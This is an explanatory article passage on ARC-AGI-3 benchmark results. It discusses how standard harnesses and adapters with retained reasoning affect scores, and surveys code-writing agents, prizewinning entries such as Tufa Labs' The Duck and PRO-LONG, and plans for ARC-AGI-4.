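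A score of 62.7% is closer to human efficiency than it may look, because a system that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about the same. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

On the standard harness, more reasoning also made GPT-6 Astra cheaper to run. Going from medium to maximum effort raised its score from 38.6% to 62.7% and lowered the cost of the run from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model finished games in fewer actions. With the adapter, it scored at least 98.4% at every effort setting from medium upwards, for less than $20,000.

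### What the standard harness leaves out

In the standard harness, a model with no tools receives each screen as text and replies with an action. Its replies stay in the conversation, so it can leave itself notes, but the harness discards the private reasoning that led to each reply.

In the version that OpenAI examined in July, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model had access to at most the last 42 screens.

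ARC Prize analyzed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, looking for the causes of low scores in the models themselves (The Decoder, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*). OpenAI read the analysis, studied GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and concluded that much of that model's confusion came from the harness. The harness didn't show the model its earlier plans or insights, so the model had to work out the game again before every action.

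OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, and the other, called compaction, summarizes a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output. The official score of 7.8% comes from the hidden games, so it isn't the baseline for this increase.

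According to its technical report, ARC Prize wanted one simple setup because developers who know the games can write software that contains much of the strategy. The score then measures the developers' intelligence as well as the model's. ARC Prize tested this with a harness from Duke University, whose developers had worked on three of the public games. On a version of another game, tr87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

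This is a good argument against harnesses designed for particular games, but it doesn't really apply to OpenAI's two settings, which have nothing to do with ARC. A person playing the games remembers their earlier thoughts, so letting a model keep its reasoning arguably makes the test fairer.

The case for the standard harness is stronger when comparing companies, because each company's adapter works differently and stores reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. But the standard harness is also biased towards models that are good at writing notes to themselves. It also can't prevent a company from training a model on thousands of similar games, which ARC Prize considers another form of overfitting.

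ARC Prize now publishes scores both on the standard harness and with an adapter. The gap can be large. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. GPT-6 Astra could work out nearly all the games when it kept its reasoning, which suggests that its main difficulty on the standard harness was keeping track of what it had learned.

Companies have reported even larger gains from complete agent systems. NVIDIA says its AVO system took Claude Opus 5 from about 30% to 100%. AVO had earlier been used to speed up code for graphics processors, so NVIDIA did not build it only for these games. But, as the software company FullStack notes, NVIDIA warned that the two results are not a controlled comparison. The 100% covers the 183 levels of the public games, and the reasoning settings also differed.

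A perfect score on the public games is weak evidence that a model can learn new games, because ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. The adapter scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are much stronger evidence, because ARC Prize measured them on games it had not published.

### Writing programs to understand a game

Many of the best game-playing agents write Python programs. Such a program may predict what an action will do, whereas a grid-puzzle solver's program turns an input grid into an output grid. The record of past moves replaces the demonstration pairs.

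Suppose an agent is learning to move a block and has this record:

```
turn   action   block before   block after
1      right    column 2       column 3
2      right    column 3       column 4
3      right    column 4       column 4
```

A program that always moves the block one column to the right reproduces the first two turns but fails on the third. The agent might add an invisible wall at column 4 to the program, or a limit of two moves. Both revised programs fit the whole record, but they can't both be right. Pressing left would tell them apart, because the block should move if there is a wall and stay put if it has used up its moves.

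The scoring encourages agents to learn as much as possible from the record of past moves before they act. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that every action used to test a rule lowers the score, while running a script on past moves does not. The agent in that study gets the location of a log file instead of the board, so it has to write code even to see the current screen. It typically makes about ten tool calls to search the log and write, run and revise a script before it decides on its next moves.

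Tufa Labs used a simpler design for "The Duck", which won a prize in June for the best entry so far in the ARC-AGI-3 track of ARC Prize 2026. ARC Prize describes it as a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that treats each game as a coding problem. The software turns the game's state into Python variables. The model then reasons, runs code, takes an action and checks the result. It can view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on part of it. When the conversation gets too long, the software deletes the oldest messages.

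Of the three June prizewinners, only The Duck wrote code. The other two showed a model pictures of the board and asked it to choose its next actions. Tufa Labs found that its model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised, and attributed its progress to pictures and better base models. Solvers for grid puzzles had also moved away from hand-made parts when they replaced hand-made languages with Python.

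Tufa Labs won the track in December with 72.56% on the private games, though Faisal doesn't say whether the winning system was a later version of The Duck. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra played different games, and Tufa Labs could design its software for the contest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 to the first eligible entry that scores 100%, and nobody has claimed it.

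Frieder scored 75.56% on the track's public leaderboard with agents that keep their knowledge in files. An agent tries a few actions at a time to test an idea, then records which rules it has confirmed, which it has ruled out, and any scripts worth reusing. It can still read these files when the conversation is too long for the model to see in full. The model's weights don't change during a game, so everything it learns has to be stored in the conversation or the files.

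### Does an agent need a model of the whole game?

An agent could write a complete simulation of a game and plan inside it, or look up what happened the last time it tried an action. *Schema* (2026) takes an approach closer to the first. Its agent builds a theory of the game, checks it against the history, and uses it to predict how experiments and plans will turn out.

PRO-LONG, by Alexis Fox and colleagues, saves everything the agent has seen and done and lets the agent search this record with code. Fox, who had also worked on the Duke harness, and co-authors won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026 for a method that Faisal describes in the same way. Agents using PRO-LONG sometimes also write a simulation, but they don't have to.

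The simpler approach, searching the history, seems to use fewer tokens for similar scores. According to Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents, the PRO-LONG research found that it used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than *Schema* and another specialized harness. Strands Agents uses PRO-LONG in its own system, with a reported score of 99.95% with Claude Opus 5. If these results hold, a model can score highly without a written simulation, at least when it is strong enough to work out the rules from the right parts of the record.

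This also limits how much of the progress on ARC-AGI-3 we can credit to program synthesis. A model can write a program that finds every turn on which the player pressed "left" without that program describing how the game works. The model may work out the rules in its reasoning and never write them as runnable code, as with GPT-6 Astra's shorthand notes.

The programs that agents write are usually for a single game. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), for example, an agent keeps its files between levels but starts each new game without them. A person who had played 20 of the games would probably bring some useful habits to the next one, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system can build up experience from game to game.

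### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on what the organizers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones. Case and Danger describe its subject as "open-ended innovation".

A test of invention may be harder to score than earlier ARC tests. A grid puzzle has one correct output and a game has a winning state, so a computer can check both exactly. The designers will need tasks where a computer can recognize a good solution that the designers did not think of.
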